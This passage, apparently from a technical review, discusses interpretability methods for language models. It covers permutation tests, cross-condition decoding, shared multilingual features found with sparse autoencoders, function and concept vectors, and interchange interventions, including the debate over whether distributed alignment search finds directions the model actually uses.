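If four of 500 shuffles reach the real score, p is 5/501, or about 0.01. To account for the search over layers, the test compares the best real match across layers with the best match across layers in each shuffle. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses this method with 500 shuffles and applies the same shuffle to every layer.

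Earlier studies had reported that image and text models become more alike as they get larger. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration largely removed this trend for measures that compare all inputs at once. Models still agreed on which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, but not on the distances between them. For k neighbours and n inputs, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), regardless of the number of dimensions. With 10 neighbours and 1,001 inputs, that is 1%.

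For the crossed design, we would shuffle the world labels among prompts with the same template, which keeps the template effect intact. For each shuffle, we would record the largest effect across layers. We need to shuffle the labels of prompts rather than pairs because the pairs aren't independent of each other, just as Vasilenko's distances aren't.

A small p-value would show that the similarity is related to the labels, but not why. If all the Middle-earth prompts contain the word "hobbit" and none of the Narnia prompts do, the p-value will be small even if the network has only detected that word.

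### Testing a decoder on a different surface form

Another approach is to train a probe, or decoder, on some surface forms and test it on others. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) calls the decoder's accuracy on those other forms the cross-condition generalization performance.

Ordinary tests of a decoder use new examples of the same kinds of input, and a decoder can pass them even if the inputs have nothing in common. Suppose a network gives four kinds of prompt perpendicular vectors:

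- questions about Middle-earth: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- questions about Narnia: (0, 1, 0, 0)
- commands about Middle-earth: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- commands about Narnia: (0, 0, 0, 1)

A decoder trained on all four inputs can identify the world perfectly by adding the first and third entries and subtracting the other two, but it has only learned two unrelated directions for each world. A decoder trained on the questions alone learns to subtract the second entry from the first. This gives 0 for every command, so the decoder identifies the world of a command no better than chance.

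The decoder can also succeed when the vectors as a whole are very different. Suppose the first entry of each vector is 1 for Middle-earth and −1 for Narnia, and the second is 5 for questions and −5 for commands. A decoder trained on questions uses the first entry and classifies every command correctly. But the question and the command about Middle-earth, (1, 5) and (1, −5), have a cosine similarity of −0.92. In the crossed design, sharing a world raises the similarity by only 0.08. The network represents the world in the same way for both templates, but the template dominates the similarity score.

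Bernardi and colleagues recorded neurons in three brain areas of monkeys during a task with four abstract images. For each image, the monkey had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct responses were reversed between two contexts, and the context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. This resembles the test with invented words, because nothing in an image indicates the context. Trials from the same context share only a tendency to occur close together in time.

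After an image appeared, a decoder could identify the context from one prefrontal area with about 90% accuracy, but it performed at chance on conditions left out of its training. In another prefrontal area, before the response to the image, accuracy on left-out conditions was about 80%. So information can be equally easy to decode in two cases but have a shared format in only one. Before the image, context had a shared format in both prefrontal areas and the hippocampus, though a test for clusters would have detected it only in the hippocampus.

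Bernardi and colleagues also studied an artificial network that received handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and reported whether each was odd or even and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a decoder could learn any of these divisions almost perfectly from the last hidden layer. But only decoders for odd versus even and small versus large generalised to left-out digits significantly better than in a control that placed the eight digits' average representations at random. This control is better than shuffled data here because it still allows ordinary decoding.

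The digit network was trained to output these two features, so their shared format could come from the training target. But when Bernardi and colleagues trained a network on a simulated version of the monkeys' task, context also acquired a shared format in a considerable fraction of training runs, even though it was neither an input nor an output.

If "Gandalf" appears in both the training questions and the test commands, a decoder that succeeds on the commands may only have learned to recognise the name. The test should therefore use new names as well as a new template. A second decoder, trained on averaged token embeddings, can show whether word vectors alone are enough to pass the same test.

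Failure is harder to interpret. The network may not represent the feature at all, may represent it differently in each surface form, or may represent it in the same format but shifted. For example, if Middle-earth and Narnia are at 1 and −1 for questions but at 4 and 2 for commands, a decoder with its boundary at 0 assigns every command to Middle-earth. Bernardi and colleagues' second measure, the parallelism score, can detect this shift because it compares the direction from one group to the other across conditions, and here that direction is the same for questions and commands.

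The arrangement can also be orderly but curved. *Cerebellar output shapes cortical preparatory activity during motor adaptation* gives the example of points on a ring. A decoder trained on the left side of the ring to separate top from bottom also works on the right side if the ring is flat, but works less well if the ring bends out of its plane. A network could therefore represent the months in a consistent circular order and still do poorly on this test.

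Some evidence suggests that the shared format matters for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, decoding accuracy on left-out conditions fell significantly in all three areas, by 0.07 to 0.11. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by a similar 0.05 to 0.07 on average, but with a much larger margin of error, and the change wasn't significant. The contrast between the two measures is therefore weaker than the significance results suggest. Both results are also correlations, and testing whether a network depends on the shared format would require changing that format and observing the output.

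## Do inputs in different languages and formats share features?

Translations are close to the pairs that a crossed design needs, because translating a text replaces most of its tokens but keeps its meaning. If "The dog is asleep" and its Chinese translation have similar hidden representations, shared words can't be the reason.

However, translation preserves some of the surface form. "¿Quién es Gandalf?" still contains "Gandalf". Numbers and punctuation often stay the same, and related languages have cognates such as "nation" and "nación", which may share tokens. Training data also include dictionaries, bilingual websites and posts that mix languages, so "dog" and "perro" sometimes occur together. Co-occurrence alone could give the two words similar vectors, as it could for "Gandalf" and "Mordor".

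### Similar states in the middle layers

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared how four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained mostly on English text and Baichuan-2 mostly on Chinese, while BLOOM has no dominant language. They put each sentence into a template and took the hidden state at the last token. At each layer, they measured how similar the translations' states were and subtracted the average similarity of non-matching sentences. Translations were more similar than non-matching sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. The pattern also appeared in BLOOM.

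The baseline corrects for the template and anisotropy. But unlike two random sentences, a sentence and its translation share a topic, and often names and numbers. A network that encoded only the topic would pass this test. A stricter control would compare each sentence with the translation of a different sentence about the same people and events.

Wu and colleagues ran a control of this kind with formal notation instead of a second language. The notation for "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" labels Eleanor as the agent and Evelyn as the recipient. They compared each of 2,233 sentences with its correct notation and with a version that swapped the two names. Both versions contain the same words, so averaged word vectors would do no better than chance at picking the correct one. In every model except BLOOM, which did little better than chance, the correct notation was more similar to the sentence,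 even after they shuffled the order of its parts. Similarity in those models therefore depended partly on who did what to whom, not just on topic or vocabulary.

Their arithmetic test is less convincing. The state for "5+3" was more similar to the state for "two plus six" than to the states for expressions with different values. But the second number in each expression had only one digit, so expressions with the same value also had first numbers at most 8 apart, such as 50 + 3 and 51 + 2. This result could therefore arise at least partly because nearby numbers have similar representations.

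### Does English act as a pivot?

If translations converge, the reason may be that the model converts everything into its main language. Wu and colleagues tested this with the logit lens, which passes an intermediate state through the model's output layer, as Chytas and Singh did with their averages. They gave Llama 3 the beginnings of 1,000 Chinese passages from Wikipedia. Between layers 17 and 31 of 32, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word. For example, after the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", the state would be closer to "write" than to its Chinese equivalent.

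In Baichuan-2 the pattern was reversed, and English text passed through states closer to Chinese tokens. BLOOM had no clear intermediate language. The tokens closest to its middle-layer states were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning, yet its states for translations of the same text still converged. So a model doesn't need a dominant language to represent translations similarly.

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different proportions of English and found that representations shared across languages developed even when neither English nor any other language was dominant. Altering a small set of features in the final layers could also change the output language, so the choice of language seems to come late.

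Llama 3's hidden states could be close to English tokens even if the model doesn't translate into English. Most of its training text was English, so the direction it uses for a concept may also be the one that most increases the probability of the English word for that concept. The logit lens would then decode a largely language-neutral state as English.

Other work finds more separation between languages. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) concludes that neurons and features associated with particular languages follow the writing system more than the grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that mechanisms for syntax are organised by language type. These results are compatible with shared features elsewhere in the same models, but they make English and Chinese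 a better test of sharing than English and Spanish, which have a common alphabet and similar grammar.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds a shared feature

Similar states show that two translations have something in common, but not what it is. A sparse autoencoder can help because researchers can inspect its features one by one. For a hidden state x, it computes an activation for each feature i and then rebuilds the state:

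aᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ), and x̂ = c + Σᵢ aᵢ·dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, eᵢ and bᵢ determine when the feature is active, and c is a fixed vector. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σᵢ aᵢ.

The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activations, which keeps most of them at zero. There are many more features than dimensions, to allow for superposition. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes autoencoders with between 10,000 and 100,000 features, only hundreds of which are active at once.

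We can find shared features by running a model on texts with the same property in several languages and checking which features respond in all of them. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) did this for properties such as number, gender and tense in 23 languages. They used Llama 3 8B and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for those languages. For each property in each language, they trained a probe on the states at layer 16 and estimated how much each feature influenced the probe's output. They then compared the 32 most influential features across languages.

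The overlap was as high as 50%, measured as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For two lists of 32, an overlap of 50% means about 21 shared features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. The multilingual features for different properties overlapped less, by 13.9% on average, so the sharing isn't just due to features that respond to everything.

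When Brinkmann and colleagues removed all features that were influential in at least two languages, the probes' average accuracy in Llama 3 fell to 61%, near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of these features lowered it to 64%. This shows what the probes rely on, but the model may rely on something else, because some features with a strong effect on a probe had a weaker effect on the model's text. In a translation task, changing a single shared feature often switched the tense, number or gender of the output, though some changes failed or produced nonsense.

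Two studies traced the computations that models perform in different languages. Ferrando and Costa-jussà, in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that Gemma 2B uses the same direction in English and Spanish to store whether a subject is singular or plural. One attention head writes this signal, and a small group of neurons in the last layers uses it to choose the matching verb form. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports a similar result for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same prompt in three languages activated similar circuits, according to Willison's (2025) summary in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

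A shared feature may have little to do with meaning. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists nine features that were active in at least four of six languages just before the answer to a reasoning problem. Six of them responded to full stops and colons before the answer, and they worked in every language because the answers were always numbers. Another responded to "is", "ist" and "es", which play the same grammatical role. The last two marked the start of a reasoning step or a change of format.

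### Two ways a sparse autoencoder can mislead

A sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several. For example, a small autoencoder might have one feature for plural nouns, while a larger autoencoder might have separate features for English, German and Turkish plurals. The measured overlap between languages would then fall, although the network has not changed.

The penalty on activations can cause a related problem, called absorption. Suppose every plural noun adds the vector p to the hidden state, and German plurals also add a perpendicular vector g, both of length 1. An autoencoder with one feature for p and one for g represents a German plural with two activations of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. It could instead use a single feature that points along p + g, with an activation of 1.41, and keep the general plural feature switched off for German. The reconstruction would be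 just as accurate, and the penalty would fall to 1.41λ. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that this solution lowers the penalty whenever one feature occurs only with a more general one. Anyone comparing active features would conclude that German doesn't share the plural feature, even though the hidden state for every German plural still contains p.

Sparse autoencoders also have the opposite problem of finding interpretable features in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to predict which other tokens would activate it. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these predictions were about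 as accurate for the random networks as for the trained one. They were near chance only when each occurrence of a token had a new random embedding.

However, most features in the random networks responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained network, features became less tied to particular tokens in deeper layers, but not in the random ones. A random network has no way to connect "dog" with "perro", so single-token features can't explain why translations share features, unless both versions contain the same name, number or punctuation mark. Running the overlap analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the overlap comes from these shared tokens.

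*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), raises a more serious doubt about whether autoencoders recover the true features. They created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four explained 71% of the variation. But three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%, almost always the most common ones.

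This matters for Brinkmann and colleagues' result because they trained their autoencoders on mostly English text. A feature that occurs only in Turkish would be rare in that text, so the autoencoder might never learn it and might represent Turkish sentences with features learned from English. The languages would then appear to share more features than they do. Brinkmann and colleagues checked that the autoencoders reconstruct other languages well, but in the artificial data good reconstruction did not guarantee that an autoencoder had found the right features.

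Korznikov and colleagues also fixed some parts of autoencoders at random values, or kept them close to those values, and tested these autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. They scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at changing specific facts in the model's output. So neither a sensible description nor a successful edit is strong evidence that an autoencoder has found a feature that the network uses.

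Some measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured how features at one stage of computation depend on features at an earlier stage, and found far fewer strong dependencies in trained networks than in random ones. Tracing connections between features, as the circuit studies do, may therefore be more informative than describing features one at a time.

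### Function vectors

We can also keep the language the same and change the format. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model will usually continue with "dirty". We can pose the same task as a multiple-choice question with "dirty" among the options. If a network represents the relation "opposite" independently of format, its hidden representations of the two prompts should have something in common.

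One candidate is the function vector, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. To find it, researchers first run the model on many prompts like the one above and record the average output of each attention head at the last token. They then break the pattern in the examples, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →", so that the model no longer knows what to do. Finally, they replace the output of one head at a time with its recorded average and measure

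effect = P(dirty | broken prompt, head replaced) − P(dirty | broken prompt).

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects. Adding it to the model's state for "fast:" can make the model answer "slow" without any examples.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested whether function vectors depend on the format of the input. They used seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, categories, and singular-plural pairs. Each relation appeared in open-ended questions in English and in French or Spanish, and in multiple-choice questions in English. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

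Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. The format therefore influenced these vectors much more than the relation did.

### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues then looked for attention heads whose outputs don't depend on the format. They computed a representational similarity matrix for each head and correlated it with a matrix that has a 1 for each pair of prompts with the same relation and a 0 for every other pair. They call the summed output of the highest-scoring heads a concept vector. Concept vectors grouped prompts mainly by relation, although the format still had some effect.

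These heads were almost entirely different from the ones in the function vectors. The five best heads for each purpose did not overlap in any of the four models, and the best 20 had at most four in common.

Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for how well they group these prompts by relation, so the grouping is partly a result of the selection. Different relations also use different kinds of words. The antonym examples include adjectives such as "hairy" and "goofy", and the category examples include nouns such as "apple", so a head that distinguished adjectives from nouns could separate the two relations in every format. Comparing antonyms and synonyms of the same words would control for this.

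Steering gives better evidence because Opiełka and colleagues tested it on new prompts. These prompts mixed English antonyms with French translations and ended with a word such as "salty". Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which token gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

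| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", probably the start of "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vectors encoded the language or format of their source prompts. The vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French, and the vector from multiple-choice prompts made it start an answer like "(a)". The concept vectors had nearly the same effect whichever prompts they came from.

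But antonyms were the only other task in these prompts, so a vector that merely suppressed translation might also have made "sweet" more likely. Adding the concept vector for a different relation would test this.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier study of Llama 3.1, measured how stable the concept vectors are. Vectors for the same relation had an average similarity of 0.8 between languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Stability increased with the number of examples in the prompt, and with only one example, prompts still clustered by format. However, adding vectors from multiple-choice prompts to open-ended prompts had almost no effect, so the transfer in the table may not be reliable.

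The concept vector sometimes matched the correct relation even when the model gave a wrong answer. When the prompt contained no examples, the 70B model answered correctly only 2% of the time with a concept vector added, compared with 58% with a function vector. The heads whose output is most stable across formats therefore aren't the main ones that make the model perform the task.

### No shared vector for "next" and "previous"

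The 2025 study also looked for concept vectors for "next" and "previous". In one kind of task, the model had to continue a familiar list, as in "Monday → Tuesday". In the other, it was given a row of symbols such as ". a c . * b . d" and had to name the letter just before or after the star. No attention head's similarities correlated above 0.16 with these concepts, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations. The 70B model nevertheless answered 98% of the list questions and 62% of the star questions correctly.

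Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the model has no general concept of "next", or at least none that their linear method can detect. They connect this to the model's poor results on letter puzzles, which involve continuing a pattern in a given alphabet. Its accuracy was 35% with the ordinary alphabet but fell to 10% when only two letters were out of place.

The two tasks may also have less in common than the word "next" suggests. The model needs knowledge from training to predict what follows Monday, but the prompt itself shows which letter is next to a star. The network may therefore solve the tasks differently, and giving them the same label doesn't guarantee that they share a latent feature that would help it.

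### How context moves a concept

Even a small change in the wording of a prompt can change a word's hidden representation. If every word moved by the same amount in the same direction, we could correct for the change by subtracting one vector. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this in 23 models with between 0.4 and 32 billion parameters. They put about 1,000 English words into a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept: w.", and into five others, such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of w." For each word w and context τ, they computed the displacement

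φ(w, τ) = r(w, τ) − r(w, neutral),

where r is the state at the word's position.

Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less, and words for concrete things deviated less from the average direction than abstract words did. These correlations were modest, between about −0.2 and −0.4.

Hu and colleagues stress that each concept moves in its own direction, but there is also a large common effect in their data. The mean squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction was between 0.43 and 0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of 38° to 50°. Unrelated directions would be about 90° apart. Subtracting a single vector would therefore remove much of the effect of the change in context, but leave a remainder that differs from word to word. That remainder could also make a decoder trained on one format fail on another.

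The part that differs between words follows a pattern that is partly shared across models. If "fork" moves in much the same way as "spoon" in one model, then how "spoon" moves in another model can help predict how "fork" moves there. Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5 7B to make such predictions for three other models. The predictions matched the real displacements better than chance, while shuffled versions scored near zero.

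They also compared how the models arrange words relative to each other within a given context. The models' arrangements resembled one another much more than they resembled those of static word embeddings, and they became less similar when the contexts were scrambled. So the word co-occurrence that static embeddings capture doesn't fully explain the shared arrangement.

Hu and colleagues suggest that concepts are stable because their relations to each other stay consistent. Their evidence is mostly agreement between different models in the same context. This is separate from whether one model keeps the same relation between "fork" and "spoon" when the context changes, which is the question that matters for prompts that share a concept but differ in format.

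## Does the network use what the inputs have in common?

Opiełka and colleagues' concept vectors sometimes matched the correct relation even when the model gave a wrong answer, so a network can represent a feature without acting on it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a small network that takes a number x, computes the hidden state h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. A probe can read x exactly from the first coordinate, but the output gives that coordinate zero weight, so changing it doesn't affect the output.

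In language models, too, neurons that correlate strongly with a concept can have little or no effect on predictions that involve it. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found this in GPT-2 XL.

The size of a feature in the hidden state doesn't indicate its importance either. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen and colleagues found that features that were easier or learned earlier tended to take up more of the representation. Suppose a network has to output an easy feature e and a hard feature f, each 1 or −1, and its state is (5e, f). With output weights of 0.2 and 1, the two features affect the output equally, but the easy one accounts for 96% of the variation in the state.

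Two networks can compute the same function with very different representations. Suppose both receive the numbers s and t and output s. One has the hidden state (s, 0), and the other has (s, 10t) but ignores the second coordinate. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) have identical states in the first network and a cosine similarity of −0.98 in the second. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyse this separation between function and representation in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, using two-layer linear networks. They find that representations have to follow the task more closely if the network must tolerate noise in its weights. The example shows why, since a small error in the output weight on the second coordinate would make the second network's output depend on t but wouldn't affect the first network's output.

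### Inserting a component from another input

To find out whether a network uses a feature, we have to change the feature and observe the output. An interchange intervention does this by replacing part of one input's hidden representation with the same part from another input. Suppose we think that prompts about Middle-earth share a component that represents their fictional world. We could test this with two prompts:

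- A: "The author who invented Mount Doom is"
- B: "Aslan lives in the land of"

A good model continues A with "Tolkien" and B with "Narnia".

We first choose a layer and a token position. Using other prompts, we subtract the average state for Narnia from the average state for Middle-earth and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v, which is our guess at the shared component. We then run the model on A and record its state a. Finally, we run the model on B, replace its state b with

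b + (a·v − b·v)·v,

and let the remaining layers continue from there. The new state has A's value along v and is otherwise the same as b.

For example, let the first coordinate represent the world, the second the kind of question, and the third the name. If a = (2, 1, 0.5), b = (−2, −1, 0.3) and v = (1, 0, 0), the new state is (2, −1, 0.3), which combines the world from A with the kind of question from B.

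If the model uses the component as a representation of the fictional world, it should now answer "Middle-earth", which is not the right answer to either prompt. If it ignores the component, it should still answer "Narnia". A component that only promoted the answer "Tolkien" would make the model answer "Tolkien". The prompts ask different questions because such a component would pass the test if both asked for the author.

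The controls use the same position in the Aslan prompt:

| Inserted component | Prediction if the model uses the world component |
|---|---|
| Value along v from the Mount Doom prompt | "Middle-earth" |
| Value along v from a Gandalf prompt | "Middle-earth" |
| Value along v from another Narnia prompt | "Narnia" |
| Value along v from a prompt about tax law | no shift towards "Middle-earth" in particular |
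| Change of the same length in a random direction | "Narnia" |

The Gandalf row tests whether the component is shared. If it is, either Middle-earth prompt should be able to supply it. The tax-law row tests whether a value from any other prompt would have the same effect.

The random direction is a weak control. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of only 1/64 with v, so a change of length 4 would move the world coordinate by about 0.06. It would probably also cause little change along most other directions that the model uses. A stricter control picks directions along which the model's states normally vary and matches the size of that variation.

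If replacing the feature's value doesn't change the answer, the model may still use the feature, because later layers can restore the old value from the name "Aslan". Repeating the replacement at all later layers, or at the name itself, can rule this out.

### Removing the component

Removal tests whether the model needs the component. We replace the state's value along v with its average over many varied prompts, m:

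a − (a·v − m)·v.

Using the average is safer than using zero, which may be an unusual value for this direction. If m is 0 in the example, the Mount Doom state changes from (2, 1, 0.5) to (0, 1, 0.5). The model should then have trouble choosing between Tolkien and Lewis. The same removal should impair its answers about Gandalf, but it should still name the opposite of "hot" correctly.

As controls, we can remove a random direction and a direction that separates two unrelated subjects, such as cities and animals. If both removals impair the answers as much as removing the direction being tested, the damage is probably general. A similar comparison suggests that Prieto and colleagues' city network uses the coordinates in its embeddings, because removing them did much more harm than removing everything else.

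The model may also answer correctly after the removal because it stores the feature in more than one place. Makelov and colleagues note that some components are normally inactive but take over when researchers disable others. Inserting a feature can therefore change an answer even when removing it does not.

### Changing the concept or the language

Translation provides a real example of this kind of recombination. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts with five example translations followed by a new word. One prompt might be to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and another to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's entire state from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

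| Layer of the copied state | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

These results are averages over 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 concepts in the source prompts and 38 in the target prompts. In the middle range, the copied state changed the language but not the concept.

This doesn't show that one state stores language and concept in separate directions. According to Dumas and colleagues, the last token has information about the output language by layer 12, but has information about the concept only from about layer 16. The state they copied in the middle range therefore had no information about the concept "book" to transfer.

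To change only the concept, the researchers replaced the states at the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and every later one. When the replacement began at layer 15 or earlier, the model tended to answer with the Chinese word for "book". As in the Aslan test, this answer combines information from both prompts and is not the correct answer to either.

But the model might still have stored "book" as a specifically German concept and translated it from German into Chinese. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for the same concept from prompts in five input languages. If a state is the sum of a concept part and a language part, averaging keeps the concept and mixes the languages:

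average state = concept + average of the language parts.

Averaging a concept's hidden representations across languages raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. If the model stored a separate version of the concept for each language, this average should have been harder to translate. Averaging over different example translations while keeping the languages fixed did not raise the probability. Averaging across languages also helped in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

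In the main version of this test, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so one of the averaged states came directly from the correct word. Copying that word could explain part of the improvement. The experiments also covered only simple concepts, and none specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

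Language and concept don't always appear in the same order, either. Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when multilingual models recalled facts. The evidence supports the existence of concept representations that work across languages, but the layers in the table apply to one model and one task.

### One feature with opposite effects

Even when a model uses a feature, the feature may push its answers in different directions in different contexts. Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, tested this in language models and image classifiers. The main idea is that, for a small change δ in the hidden state, the effect on an output is approximately

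g·δ = Σᵢ gᵢ·δᵢ,

where gᵢ measures how strongly that output responds to coordinate i. The change δ can be the same in two contexts while g differs.

For example, suppose a feature raises the activations of two neurons by 1 each. An output with weights (0.6, −0.1) on those neurons rises by 0.5, one with weights (0.1, −0.6) falls by 0.5, and one with weights (0.5, −0.5) doesn't change. A probe would find the feature equally easily in all three cases. Intervening on the feature and measuring only the third output would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use it.

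Shu first looked for a common encoding in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models read prompts that assigned attributes to two people, and the feature was whether the attributes matched. Shu divided the hidden state into four blocks of coordinates and used one type of question to estimate a direction for this feature. In every block, that direction perfectly separated matching from non-matching attributes for 256 new pairs of names and another type of question.

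Shu then inserted the same change into two presentations of the task, called Direct and Alias, and measured how it shifted the choice between "red" and "blue". In Qwen2.5, the average shift was +0.0065 logits (the scores that the model converts into probabilities) for Direct prompts and −0.0018 for Alias prompts. The model chose the correct colour in 82% of the Alias prompts, so it hadn't simply failed on them.

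These effects are tiny. A shift of 0.0065 logits changes a 50% probability by less than 0.2 percentage points. The result comes from 52 pairs of names. The Alias prompts also differed from the Direct prompts in wording, length and the position of the question, so it isn't clear which difference caused the reversal. In Llama-3.2, the shift stayed positive for "red" and "blue". For "orange" and "purple", it was positive with Direct prompts but indistinguishable from zero with Alias prompts.

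Shu ran a cleaner test on ViT-B/16, an image classifier, because it allowed two outputs from the same run to be compared. Shu slightly changed the background of bird photos and measured how this affected the model's preference between two species. Shu then reduced the response of 384 selected neurons to the background change by 10%. On 264 new photos, this increased the background's average effect on the choice between American coot and brambling, but decreased its average effect on the choice between black swan and ruffed grouse. A second group of neurons showed the reverse pattern.

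Weakening a neuron's response can increase a feature's effect on an output. In the numerical example, if the second neuron's change falls from 1 to 0.9, the first output's shift grows from 0.5 to 0.51 because the neuron cancels less of it. The second output's shift shrinks from −0.5 to −0.44. Whether a neuron strengthens or opposes a feature's effect therefore depends on which output we measure.

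These effects were also very small, between 0.00008 and 0.0004 logits. An earlier test, in which the selected neurons had to be adjacent in the model's numbering, showed no clear opposition. Shu got the stronger results after allowing scattered groups. The new photos still provide a fair test because Shu chose those groups using separate images. The study shows that such reversals can occur, but doesn't show that they have much influence on ordinary predictions.

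### Can an intervention create its own evidence?

Researchers often don't know a feature's direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction along which swapping activations between inputs changes the output as predicted. Makelov and colleagues argue that this search can find a direction the model doesn't normally use.

Their three-coordinate network illustrates the problem. Its state is (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5. If we replace the first state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the second's, the first state becomes (3, 2, 1). The output is twice the second coordinate plus the third, so it becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the intervention had transferred the input. But the network ignores the first coordinate, and the second is always zero in normal operation. The intervention used the difference in the first coordinate to change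 the second, which can affect the output.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". The correct next word is "Ann", which the model finds partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this information in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer.

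The MLP's 3,072 activations pass through a matrix that produces only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect on the rest of the model. As a control, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of each direction that doesn't affect the matrix's output and repeated the exchange. The table shows how much each exchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

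| Exchange | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Entire MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that normally does nothing, and exchanging the whole layer didn't reproduce the effect. The residual-stream direction passed the control.

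Wu and colleagues, who include the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". In their view, if an exchange changes only 4% of answers, the search has failed to find the feature. Their own search in the residual stream found an exchange that changed about 70%. They also point out that the preference measure can show a large effect when behaviour barely changes. If an exchange lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues used the measure because several parts of a model may send the same signal, so three parts with an effect of about 50% each could together change the answer.

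Wu and colleagues' main objection is that the control can reject a direction the network uses. In the small network, (0, 0, 1) is such a direction. Removing the part the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they exchange this component between x = 5 and x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

However, this result depends on the vector's length. The exchange formula assumes a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If we rescale it to length 1, the output is 5, so the direction passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes too, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction, and the control reduces every candidate to it. The control therefore can't settle the dispute in this example, whichever version we use.

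The two groups also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the small network's coordinates can make the misleading direction serve as the genuine one. In GPT-2, the rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, and they consider that implausible. Their control is most convincing when other evidence also indicates which parts of the model carry the signal, as it did for the name task.

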